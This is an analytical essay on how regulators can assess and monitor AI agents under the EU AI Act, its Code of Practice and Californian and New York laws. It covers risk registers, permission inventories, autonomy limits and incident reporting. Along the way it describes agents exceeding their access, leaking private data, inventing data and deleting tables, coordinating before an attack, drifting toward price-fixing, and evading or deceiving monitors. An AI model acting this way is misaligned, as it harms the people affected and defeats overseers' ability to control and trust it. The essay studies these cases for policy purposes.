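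**The agent reveals that someone is looking for a job.** An applicant's email address stops working just before her interview, so the agent finds her work address online and writes to her there. A colleague who shares the mailbox tells her manager. The harm is to her privacy, a fundamental right, and the provider could have prevented it by letting the agent write only to addresses that applicants supply. The only reason to leave this harm out is that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen it.

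That excuse is getting weaker, because each incident a company discloses can extend what the next provider has to foresee. Few people in 2024 would have predicted the email. But by the end of 2026, Anthropic had disclosed the case of the real government form, and a regulator could argue that any provider should now expect an agent to look for a substitute when something it needs is missing.

A harm left out of the file can still be unlawful. Data protection law still applies to the email, and liability law determines whether the applicant can claim compensation.

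### When the purpose is "any office task"

The recruitment agent has a clear purpose, but many agents do whatever their users ask. The provider of a general office assistant might hope to avoid the high-risk rules by never mentioning recruitment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would prevent this. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service does not exclude recruitment if the advertising shows a manager using the assistant to shortlist job applicants.

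The guidelines are not binding, and they appear to still be a draft as of November 2026. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

Under this approach, an agent can become high-risk because of one task within a larger job. Mona, the agent that managed a café in Stockholm, also found the café's staff. If a new agent sold for running cafés after December 2027 chose between job applicants, its provider would probably need an Article 9 file, even though serving coffee is not listed in Annex III.

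A provider that wants to avoid this can clearly exclude recruitment in all its materials. Suppose a company of sixty people uses the assistant to sort CVs anyway. By changing the intended purpose, the company legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to write the Article 9 file itself. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the original provider would normally have to help by sharing technical documents and known weaknesses and giving access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use.

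The company must then foresee the agent's risks but has no right to information from the firm that knows most about them. The rule is fair to a provider that has told customers not to use its agent for recruitment. But it does little to protect applicants, because an office manager who sorts CVs with a general assistant is unlikely to know that the law now treats the company as a provider.

### Is a general agent too open-ended to assess?

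Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that the problem is more fundamental than classification. In his view, assessing risk as the Act does requires a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity are calculable. He thinks general agents have none of these, and that better data and more careful testing won't help.

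His argument about purpose is the most persuasive. A purpose such as "helping users" is too vague to suggest any particular risk, while "ranking applicants" misdescribes an assistant that also books travel and writes code. The draft guidelines address the legal side of this problem by making a provider with a vague purpose take on the duties for every high-risk use it hasn't excluded. But they don't make those duties possible to fulfil, because the provider would have to foresee the risks of recruitment, lending and teaching for customers it has never met.

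Faroldi compares a coffee machine, which people can misuse in a small number of ways, with a coding agent, which can do almost anything a computer can do. This comparison has the same weakness as counting ten trillion sequences of actions, since most of the differences between the possible behaviours don't matter. The Act also requires a provider to consider only the *reasonably foreseeable* misuses, not all of them. And if an agent discovers a harmful combination of actions by itself, that isn't misuse.

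On calculating risk, Faroldi argues that an agent changes the odds by acting. Sending an email or modifying a file can create a danger that did not exist when someone estimated the risk. That is true, but a driverless car also changes its surroundings by braking or pulling over, and researchers can still measure its risk because nearly all its harms are crashes.

Faroldi accepts that people can calculate the risk of an agent in a closed setting, such as a coding agent in an isolated environment or a medical assistant that follows a fixed protocol, and he proposes different rules for bounded and general agents. His proposal therefore depends on which agents count as bounded. The recruitment agent has a narrow task, but with a mailbox and web access it can reach almost anyone. If it could write only to applicants, at the addresses they gave, it would be much closer to his medical assistant.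 His argument is strong against relying on a statement of purpose to identify the risks of an agent with broad permissions, but weaker against assessing agents at all.

### When the agent's memory changes the rankings

Nannini and colleagues are more confident that the Act can cover agents. They argue that its requirements depend on what an agent does and whom it affects, so a provider should begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the recruitment agent, that inventory would include web searches and outgoing email. Someone who read those two entries together might well foresee the message to the applicant's workplace.

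They see drift as a harder problem. Suppose that in spring the recruiters happen to reject several people with gaps in their CVs. The agent notes in its memory that this employer prefers continuous employment. By autumn it is ranking parents who took time off to raise children below other applicants, although nobody has changed the model or the instructions.

Under Article 3(23), a *substantial modification* is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. A system that has undergone one needs a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three situations:

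| What changes | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses between documented tools or uses information from the current session | No, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented this |
| The model itself keeps learning from data collected in use | Possibly, if the initial assessment did not cover it |
| The agent's behaviour drifts through memory or new combinations of tools | Possibly, but the provider may be unable to tell |

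Under this definition, a change that the provider planned for doesn't trigger a new assessment. This encourages providers to plan ahead, but also to describe future changes as broadly as possible. A provider that wrote "the agent adapts to recruiters' preferences" might claim to have foreseen the lower rankings for parents. That claim should fail unless the provider had also tested how stored preferences affect the rankings.

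Older product law doesn't settle the matter. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, its general guide to EU product rules, changed software counts as a new product if three conditions hold: the update changes the product's functions or performance in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment, the hazard has changed or the risk has grown, and someone supplies the product or puts it into service again. This test works for an update released on a particular day. But the recruitment agent changed over six months in the same office, and nobody supplied it again. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

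They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot meet the Act's requirements, and they call this the current legal position. That was premature when they wrote in April 2026, because the requirements had not begun to apply, and legislators have since postponed them. But the conclusion is convincing as a description of what a provider will have to show from December 2027, because a provider can't demonstrate that its assessment still holds without knowing whether the agent still behaves as it did when assessed.

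The conclusion applies only to drift that the provider can't trace. A provider with versioned records could find the note about continuous employment and the date it appeared. Nannini and colleagues warn that nobody has yet published validated methods for showing that groups of agents comply, so providers of such groups may have no way to satisfy the law.

### Foreseeing risks for the most capable models

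The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models. These rules don't depend on an intended purpose. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the Commission places it in this category.

The Code of Practice describes how providers can meet these duties. A provider that signs it has to identify systemic risks in two ways.

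One is an open search, in which the provider considers what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how people are likely to use it, then lists the risks that could follow. A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, would have a significant impact on the EU market and could spread widely through the companies and people who use the model. Possible sources of risk include working autonomously, evading human oversight, colluding with other AI systems and "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard to legal duties.

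The provider must also assess four risks whatever the search finds:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model helps someone cause harm with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to direct the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence:** the model helps someone carry out cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts people's behaviour, for example by deceiving them.

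The provider then develops scenarios and tests the model, including as part of an agent with tools. The tests must be open-ended and designed to bring out unexpected behaviour. The provider must also leave a safety margin for the limits of its assessment and withhold a model whose risks are unacceptable.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to European Parliament Research, only harmonised standards create a presumption that a provider complies with the Act, and the Commission hasn't yet requested any for these models. Gardhouse and colleagues, by contrast, write that following the Code creates this presumption.

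Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act as a whole fits agents poorly, but they rate these duties well above Articles 9 and 15 because the duties combine demanding tests, scenarios, outside evaluators and repeated assessment. Faroldi disagrees, arguing that the rules for these models still expect the provider to foresee and list harms before release. He also says the rules rely on safeguards such as filtering inputs and outputs, which don't stop harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps.

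The recruitment agent example supports part of each view. None of the agent's three omitted harms would probably count as systemic. The advertising bill and the email are too small. Identical rejections across a whole country might be large enough, but an older and weaker model could also cause them, so they aren't specific to the most advanced capabilities. The open search is more ambitious than Article 9, but it covers only very large harms.

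Open-ended tests could still help indirectly. They might show the model's provider that the model looks for another way to reach someone when a message fails. If the provider told its customers, the recruitment firm could foresee the email to the applicant's workplace. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models a good understanding of the models' capabilities and limitations. But Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty too vague to guarantee such a warning. A provider might offer only general caveats, and its customers have few ways to demand more.

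*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) identifies a similar gap in the Code. Providers have to consider how others might foreseeably build their models into agents, but nobody has explained how far this duty extends. It could mean testing the model with a mailbox and a calendar, or with every tool a customer might connect. The Code also recognises that interactions between agents can cause harm even when no single output is harmful, but it gives no guidance on how to prevent this or whether the model's provider is responsible.

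Gardhouse and colleagues use Project Vend's shop to show that even extensive assessment has limits, since the researchers could not have anticipated the creative methods that customers used. That is a fair point about the forged board minutes, but the project's first phase had already revealed the general weakness. It would be reasonable to require a provider to foresee that people will try new tricks, though not which ones.

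### Closed definitions in California and New York

Two American states have chosen a much narrower duty. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

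- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered the same four kinds of weapons, and conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act largely into line with California's definition, and it takes effect in January 2027.

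These definitions limit both which harms count and how they must come about. They overlap with three of the EU Code's four mandatory risks but have no equivalent of the fourth, harmful manipulation, or of the Code's open search. The advantage is that developers know what they must assess, and a regulator can check whether a published plan covers all three routes without arguing about what else the developer should have considered.

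A legal definition of risk can exclude an accident that is easy to foresee. Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant misreads a sensor and opens the wrong valve, and the explosion kills 120 people. Nobody made a weapon, the agent did nothing that would be murder or assault, and it never escaped anyone's control, so the event falls outside California's definition. New York's 2025 bill might have covered it if the same mistake by a human operator would have been criminally negligent to the required degree. Engineers have listed explosions as a risk at chemical plants for decades, but under California's definition the model's developer would have no duty to assess that risk.

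## What can regulators require before release that does not depend on a complete list?

If a bank declines every payment that would take a company card past €1,500 a month, an agent can't exceed that limit on the card, even if nobody predicted the cause, such as a fraudulent seller or a duplicated order. Regulators can require similar measures. Some depend only on knowing what an agent can do. Others set a standard for the agent's results or for the company's search for hazards, and these rely on foresight more than they first appear to.

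### Listing powers instead of harms

Nannini and colleagues recommend an inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Most of it is far easier to complete than a list of harms, because somebody had to grant each permission and an engineer can read the actions and connections from the agent's settings. The people affected are harder to list. They include the recipient of an email, the audience of a post and anyone whose account the agent changes through another company's software, and some won't know an agent is involved.

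Once the permissions are on paper, the provider can remove those that the task doesn't need. Suppose a manager has an assistant that summarises her email, and it can read, send and delete messages. Summarising requires only reading, so the company removes the other two permissions:

| What the assistant might do | After the change |
|---|---|
| It sends the payroll to a stranger who asks for it | Impossible |
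| It accepts a supplier's new terms | Impossible |
| It deletes a court summons that looks like junk mail | Impossible |
| It leaves the summons out of the summary | Still possible |
| It includes a colleague's diagnosis in a summary that the whole team reads | Still possible |

By withholding permission to send or delete, the company could have prevented the first three harms, and every other harm that requires those actions, without thinking of any of them in advance. The manager would then have to write her own replies. If she sends 40 a day and the assistant used to save her half a minute on each, she loses 20 minutes a day. The company could let the assistant save drafts for her to send, but if she sends all 40 without reading them, she has in effect restored its permission to send.

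Nannini and colleagues recommend that the software connecting the model to the mailbox leave out the delete function, because telling the model not to delete messages wouldn't be enough. They also recommend issuing login details for one action at a time, so that an agent doesn't have access to the payment system while it is reading the news.

Some permissions include many others. An inventory may accurately list "runs programs" as something an agent does, but a program can do almost anything the computer allows, including sending email by another route. The inventory for such an agent has to cover everything the computer can reach.

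An inventory can also be wrong, because it describes the set-up the company believes it has. Most of the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations were not supposed to reach the internet, so an accurate record of the plan would have been wrong about what the agents could do. A regulator should therefore ask for a demonstration as well as an inventory. Checking whether an agent can send email is much easier than checking whether it will ever send a harmful email. A tester can try to send a message from the assistant's account, confirm that it fails, and repeat the attempt after each change to the software.

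### Limiting the size and permanence of a mistake

A spending cap limits the cost of an agent's mistakes but doesn't prevent them. The cap applies to each customer separately. If 500 companies use the same buying agent with a monthly cap of €1,500, and a faulty update makes every copy spend the full amount, the total is €750,000 a month. To limit the total, a regulator would need a second limit at the provider, such as an automatic pause when spending across all customers rises sharply. Caps also make people with good reasons to exceed them wait for someone to approve a large order.

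Making actions reversible helps even with harms that nobody has predicted or priced. After inventing 212 postcodes, the coding agent deleted the old table of orders. If the database had kept deleted tables for 30 days, the shop could have compared the two versions and corrected the addresses, even though nobody had expected the agent to make up data. The shop would have had to pay for some extra storage. But some actions can't be undone, such as telling a supplier about an employee's operation by email, and a parcel sent to the wrong address may not come back.

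Nannini and colleagues argue that the AI Act's rules on human oversight can require a person to confirm an agent's irreversible actions before it takes them. This applies to high-risk systems when checking afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk. To avoid long delays, they suggest software that identifies which planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval and lets the others continue. For example, the paper order can go ahead while a manager decides whether to approve the chair. They also cite a warning by the legal scholar Melanie Fink that the person in charge can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that he or she could not realistically have prevented. Somebody who approves 200 actions a day is exposed to this kind of blame.

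Staged release limits the number of people exposed to a fault before anyone discovers it. Suppose that the buying agent fails in some unforeseen way on one order in 10,000, and that each customer places 500 orders every three months:

| Customers | Orders in three months | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50 | 25,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 500 | 250,000 | 25 | Almost 100% |

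A provider that spends three months at each of the first two stages will probably see the fault after about three failures instead of 25, if someone recognises it. But the other 450 customers have to wait six months. California uses a similar sequence for driverless cars, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public. A small trial can't reveal hazards that come from scale, such as Waymo's shortage of remote staff in a citywide power cut.

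A regulatory sandbox puts the trial under official supervision. (It is different from the isolated computer that engineers call a sandbox.) Article 57 of the AI Act requires each EU country to provide at least one, alone or with other countries. Companies can use it to develop and test AI systems for a limited time under an agreed plan. The authority helps to identify risks and can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaking the Act, though it still has to compensate anyone it harms.

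Regulatory sandboxes come from finance, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. They can help find hazards that aren't on any list, because people from outside the company watch a real system at work and the company has less reason to hide what goes wrong. But supervision takes a lot of officials' time, so a sandbox can admit only a small fraction of the agents on the market. Companies that volunteer may also be more careful than the rest.

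### As safe as a careful and competent driver

A regulator can set a standard for results and leave the company to decide how to meet it. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

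This standard is stricter than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Studies that find driverless cars crash less often than human drivers in general therefore don't by themselves show that the cars meet it.

The standard of a careful and competent driver can cover a hazard that nobody has named. After the Cruise collision, for example, such a driver would have stopped to look. A court or regulator can reach that conclusion even if no register lists the scenario, but it is hard to do so before the car goes on sale.

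Regulators can require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. New international rules for automated driving, which a UN forum approved on 24 June 2026, take this approach. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written about the drafts, explains that a manufacturer must show its system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that virtual test environments must meet credibility criteria. These criteria matter because a simulation can contain only the dangers that someone built into it.

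The drafts use general requirements rather than numerical limits on crashes, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). One is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which applies to any cause of a collision. But the safety case must also show that the manufacturer has identified hazards and reduced them, and Inside Global Tech reports that authorities will check whether its scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Manufacturers therefore still need a list of hazards, as one part of the safety case. The EU had already taken a similar approach in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex. Because automated driving is so complex, those rules supplement driving tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

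The UN forum adopted the rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer needs only one approval to sell in all of them. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide whether to make the rules law. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't adopt the text as regulation.

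The version under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force in November 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The rules will take effect unless more than a fifth of those countries object, which means at least 13 of the 62 counted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A UN official told the news agency AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

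A regulator could require a buying agent to be as careful as a competent purchasing clerk. This standard would cover the email about the back operation. But without records of how often clerks make such mistakes, a provider could not show before release that its agent makes fewer, so the standard would be more useful for judging incidents than for preventing them.

### Requiring a sound search for hazards

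When results are hard to measure, a regulator can inspect how the company looks for risks. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this management-based regulation in a 2003 article. They distinguished it from rules that prescribe a technology, such as a chimney filter, and from rules that limit an outcome, such as the amount of smoke. Under management-based rules, the company has to study its own operations, plan how to control the hazards and keep records that an inspector can check. Coglianese and Lazer thought this worked best when companies differ greatly and regulators can't easily measure the results, both of which are true of agents.

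Food safety is the best-known example. In the United States and the EU, many food companies must identify the points in their process where contamination could occur, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether they meet them. There is some evidence that the approach can work elsewhere. Lori Bennear's 2007 study of American factories found that toxic releases fell more in states that required companies to plan how to prevent pollution.

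According to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, the new draft rules for driverless cars also rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the UN meeting report that contains this explanation.

One objection is that the company still has to foresee the hazards. Even if a regulator requires a thorough search, a company that is bad at searching will produce a shorter list than one that is good at it, however well formatted the list is. Cooks have known for generations that undercooked chicken makes people ill, but the provider of a new agent may be searching for something that has never happened.

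A regulator can at least require evidence of how much the search missed. If two teams analyse the same system separately, an estimate that biologists use for counting fish in a lake applies to their lists:

total hazards ≈ (hazards found by team A × hazards found by team B) / hazards found by both

For Potts and colleagues' two workshops on a hospital clinic, the formula gives a total of at least 72 × 61 / 30 ≈ 146 hazards, so the workshops together found at most about 70% of them. Software engineers have used this method since the 1990s to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed. It assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. Counting one hazard as two because the teams worded it differently makes the estimate too high.

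The search for risks also has to cover people outside the company. Nannini and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, deals with risks to the organisation that adopts the standard, while the draft European standard on quality management deals with risks to people outside the provider. A company could therefore have an effective, certified process for protecting itself from lawsuits and bad publicity, and still pay little attention to the employee whose operation its agent disclosed.

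Management-based rules also require evidence that inspectors can check. Nannini and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers 30 products. Fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed formal safety policies, and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Some may have good processes that they keep private, but a regulator can't rely on those. Requiring every provider to document its search for risks would cost a large company a few salaries, while a firm of five people might have to stop developing its product for a month.

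### Limiting how long an agent works alone

The AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that such a threshold misses agents that become more capable by reasoning for longer during use. Counting the calculations made during use wouldn't solve this, because an agent can store its conclusions and reuse them later, and many copies can work on one problem at once. Osogami proposes counting an agent's actions instead.

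A developer or deployer would give the regulator three things:

- **Action space:** what the agent may do by itself.
- **Autonomy limit:** how many actions it may take before a person has to intervene.
- **Safety evidence:** records and tests showing that shorter sequences are safe.

In the simplest version, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. The count can leave out steps with no outside effect, such as internal reasoning. If the buying agent takes 60 outside actions a week and its limit is five, it has to stop for a person 12 times a week. To raise the limit to six, the provider needs enough evidence that sequences of up to five actions carry very low risk.

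An autonomy limit works without anyone having to name a hazard, because it interrupts harmful and harmless sequences alike. But it doesn't prevent harm from a single action. Osogami assumes that developers will exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, but the email about the operation was one ordinary message to a supplier. The evidence also can't cover every sequence. An agent with 20 possible actions has 160,000 possible sequences of four actions and 3.2 million of five, while an agent with three has only 81 and 243. An autonomy limit is therefore much more convincing for an agent with few permissions.

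It is also unclear whose actions should count toward a limit when agents work together. Osogami suggests treating the agents as one network with a combined limit, but admits to having no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. OpenAI's agents did something similar before the attack on Hugging Face. A separate limit for each agent would have interrupted all of them, but each person who checked might have seen only a few harmless-looking messages.

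Osogami is mainly concerned with threats to human survival, and intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy. If each extra action required three months of evidence, raising the limit from five actions to 45 would take ten years. That delay is harder to justify for an agent that orders coffee.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises companies to assess risks before they deploy an agent, limit its autonomy and its access to tools and data, decide when a person must approve its actions, add technical controls, and train users. A company can set a strict limit for payments and a loose one for web searches, which makes more sense than treating the two alike. But the framework depends partly on the company's own judgement about which actions are dangerous, and it gives regulators no power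 to fine a company that judges badly.

### Measuring broken rules, or teaching agents the law

For agents in closed settings, Faroldi wants to measure risk as a property of the agent and its environment together. One way is to compare what the agent does with the best it could have done, which works only if someone knows what the best would be. The other is to write down rules that the agent must not break, then add up the violations, weighted by how likely they are. With invented figures for the coding agent, and a score for how serious each violation would be, the calculation might look like this:

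| Rule | Chance of a violation per task | Seriousness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete data without keeping a copy | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| Use only the permitted databases | 0.5% | 20 | 0.1 |
| Never enter a value that has no source | 2% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 0.4 |

Someone still has to think of the rules, but the last rule covers every kind of invented value. Faroldi recommends that standards bodies develop such measures for agents. Estimating the probabilities in the table would require many test runs under realistic conditions, so he restricts the method to closed settings.

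Faroldi models the regulation of general agents on the way societies govern people. Laws tell people what they must and must not do without first listing everything a person might do, and people can understand these rules and take them into account. He argues that this approach suits beings that respond to reasons, whose behaviour is too varied for physical restraints alone, and whose motives others can't reliably observe. In his view, sufficiently general agents can meet all three conditions if their developers design them properly.

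*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. The law would place duties on the agents directly. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary because language models can already read and reason about laws as written.

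The law has an advantage over a risk register because legislators and judges have written broad prohibitions over centuries, often in response to harms that nobody expected. A duty not to deceive people for money covers frauds that no one has invented yet. But many of an agent's mistakes are legal, such as ordering 6,000 napkins for a small café or signing a bad three-year contract.

Knowing the law also doesn't ensure that an agent obeys it. Claude Opus 5 moved towards price-fixing in the simulated vending business even after recognising that it might be illegal. Faroldi's own condition is that motives are hard to observe, and if nobody can reliably distinguish an agent that accepts the law from one that complies only while people are watching, a provider can't prove before release that its agent accepts the law. Faroldi also acknowledges that building agents that accept the law is technically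 demanding.

Human law also relies on consequences such as losing money or going to prison, and it is unclear what either would mean for an agent. In practice, the company would bear the penalty, and its incentives would matter more than the agent's. Law-following is therefore better used as an additional safeguard than as a reason to give an agent more permissions. No regulator yet requires it before release, although the EU's Code of Practice tells providers to consider a model's tendency to ignore the law.

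### Leaving a margin, or refusing release

Engineers build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect, partly because they know their estimates could be wrong. A regulator could treat forecasts of an agent's failures the same way. OpenAI's worst forecast in its study of simulated conversations was too low by a factor of about 21. If a regulator would tolerate 100 failures per million tasks, and errors of that size are possible, it should insist on a forecast below five per million. The provider would then have to do much more testing or accept tighter limits on the agent.

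A safety margin protects only against failures that someone has measured. If the tests never included a mailbox, multiplying the estimated rate of wrong orders by 21 gives no protection against emails about operations. To prevent those emails, the provider has to remove the agent's email access, or the regulator has to refuse release.

Refusal is routine in some industries. Sidley explains that European authorities approve each type of car before anyone can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own. Under the AI Act, most providers of systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III also assess their own compliance. The recruitment agent could therefore go on sale before any official has reviewed it, and the authority would have no chance to refuse it.

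Kaminski argues that risk regulation has a built-in preference for fixing a technology so that people can use it, when sometimes it would be better not to use it at all. She calls this preference "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. The alternative is precaution, or restricting something before anyone has proved that it is dangerous. Kaminski also warns that risk regulation can make policy decisions look like technical ones. When a provider reports that the remaining risk is "acceptable", it has also decided who should bear that risk, often without asking the people affected.

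Precaution is most attractive when a mistake would be permanent. Osogami cites Michael Cohen and colleagues, who argue that developers should never build dangerously capable agents that plan over long periods far better than people do. Such an agent might behave well in tests and pursue its own aims afterwards, and testing it in the real world could cause irreversible harm. If they are right, no evidence a provider could give a regulator before release would be enough to justify approving such an agent.

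The case against precaution is that delay also harms people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. In a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, for example, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled releasing driverless cars when they were only 10% safer than the average human driver. In most of their scenarios, this saved more lives than waiting until the cars were nearly perfect. The people who die during the wait are hard to identify, so a regulator gets less blame for their deaths than for a crash involving a car it approved.

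A regulator therefore has to compare an agent with whatever people will use in its place. Keeping a safer car off the road can lead to more deaths. But if an authority bars the buying agent from reading the office mailbox until its provider can show that messages stay confidential, the agent can still order the paper. A clerk will have to copy the delivery notices into a spreadsheet, which might take ten minutes a day.

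## What can regulators learn after release, and how fast?

Suppose the buying agent gets access to the office mailbox and tells a supplier about an employee's back operation. On the next invoice, the supplier's clerk wishes the employee a quick recovery, and the office manager wonders how the clerk knew. Nobody had listed this harm, but it can now be added to the risk register at this company and at the other 499 that use the same agent. For that to happen, someone has to notice the event, record what the agent did, report it, compare it with similar events and revise the register.

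### Five steps that can each fail

In this case, the manager noticed only because the clerk was friendly. The manager can't see the supplier's inbox, so without the note on the invoice he might never have found out.

To record the event, the company needs logs of what the agent read and did. If the company deletes them after a month and the invoice arrives in the sixth week, the manager can read the email but can't find out what led to it. She could ask the agent, but Eurasia Review warns that an agent's fluent explanation can't replace logs and accounts from the people affected.

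Reporting the event can be against the company's interests. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors its agent closely collects evidence against itself, while one that hardly monitors it can plausibly claim ignorance. One finding can also cause trouble with several regulators. For example, if a bank finds bias through monitoring that a financial regulator requires, that finding may also show that the bank has broken data protection law and the AI Act.

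Regulators can't easily compare events when companies describe similar ones differently. One company may call an event a safety anomaly, another a cyber incident and a third a research artefact. Regulators may not learn much even from a well-described event, because an agent's behaviour varies. Reed and colleagues say a single breach offers little insight into whether the same agent, or a similar one, will do it again.

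Finally, someone has to revise the list and make the new entry broad enough to cover similar cases. An entry such as "The agent mentions back operations" would not cover an oncology appointment. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the test continued.

If each of the five steps works four times out of five, independently of the others, only a third of events lead to a better list:

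0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

On average, the harm would then happen three times before anyone learned from it. Most laws focus on the third step, reporting, because a regulator can set a deadline for it.

### Monitoring and reporting under the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must have a written plan for doing this and must use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The data can come from deployers, who must also monitor the system. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Providers and deployers must normally keep any automatically generated logs they control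 for at least six months.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights also counts, so the recruitment agent's email to an applicant's workplace might qualify if it broke data protection law.

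The Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models has similar deadlines, with an extra one for cybersecurity. All of them are upper limits:

| Event | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

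A company can send an incomplete first report and add to it later. Under the Code, it must update the EU's AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code also tells companies to look beyond their own systems for incidents, for example in news reports and incident databases.

These deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, so they don't make it search harder for problems. A provider that collects good data under Article 72 will find near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), but it doesn't have to report them. Under the Code, a report can include data on near misses, but only if they seem connected to a serious incident that has already happened.

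Articles 72 and 73 cover high-risk systems, so they will have little effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. The buying agent isn't high-risk, so Article 73 will never require its provider to report the email about the operation.

### Higher thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of event:

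- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

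The last kind doesn't require harm, so it covers a narrow group of near misses, though not deception in a test designed to provoke it. The public can also report incidents. Developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law does not require an independent audit.

New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Before its 2026 amendments, the act would have covered more near misses, including cases where a model acted without a user's request in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm.

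High reporting thresholds save officials from reading thousands of reports about trivial incidents. But they also mean that officials learn mainly about disasters, or about models that seem close to causing one. A developer whose agent sends a false tip to the police would not have to report it in either state.

### What counts as a control incident?

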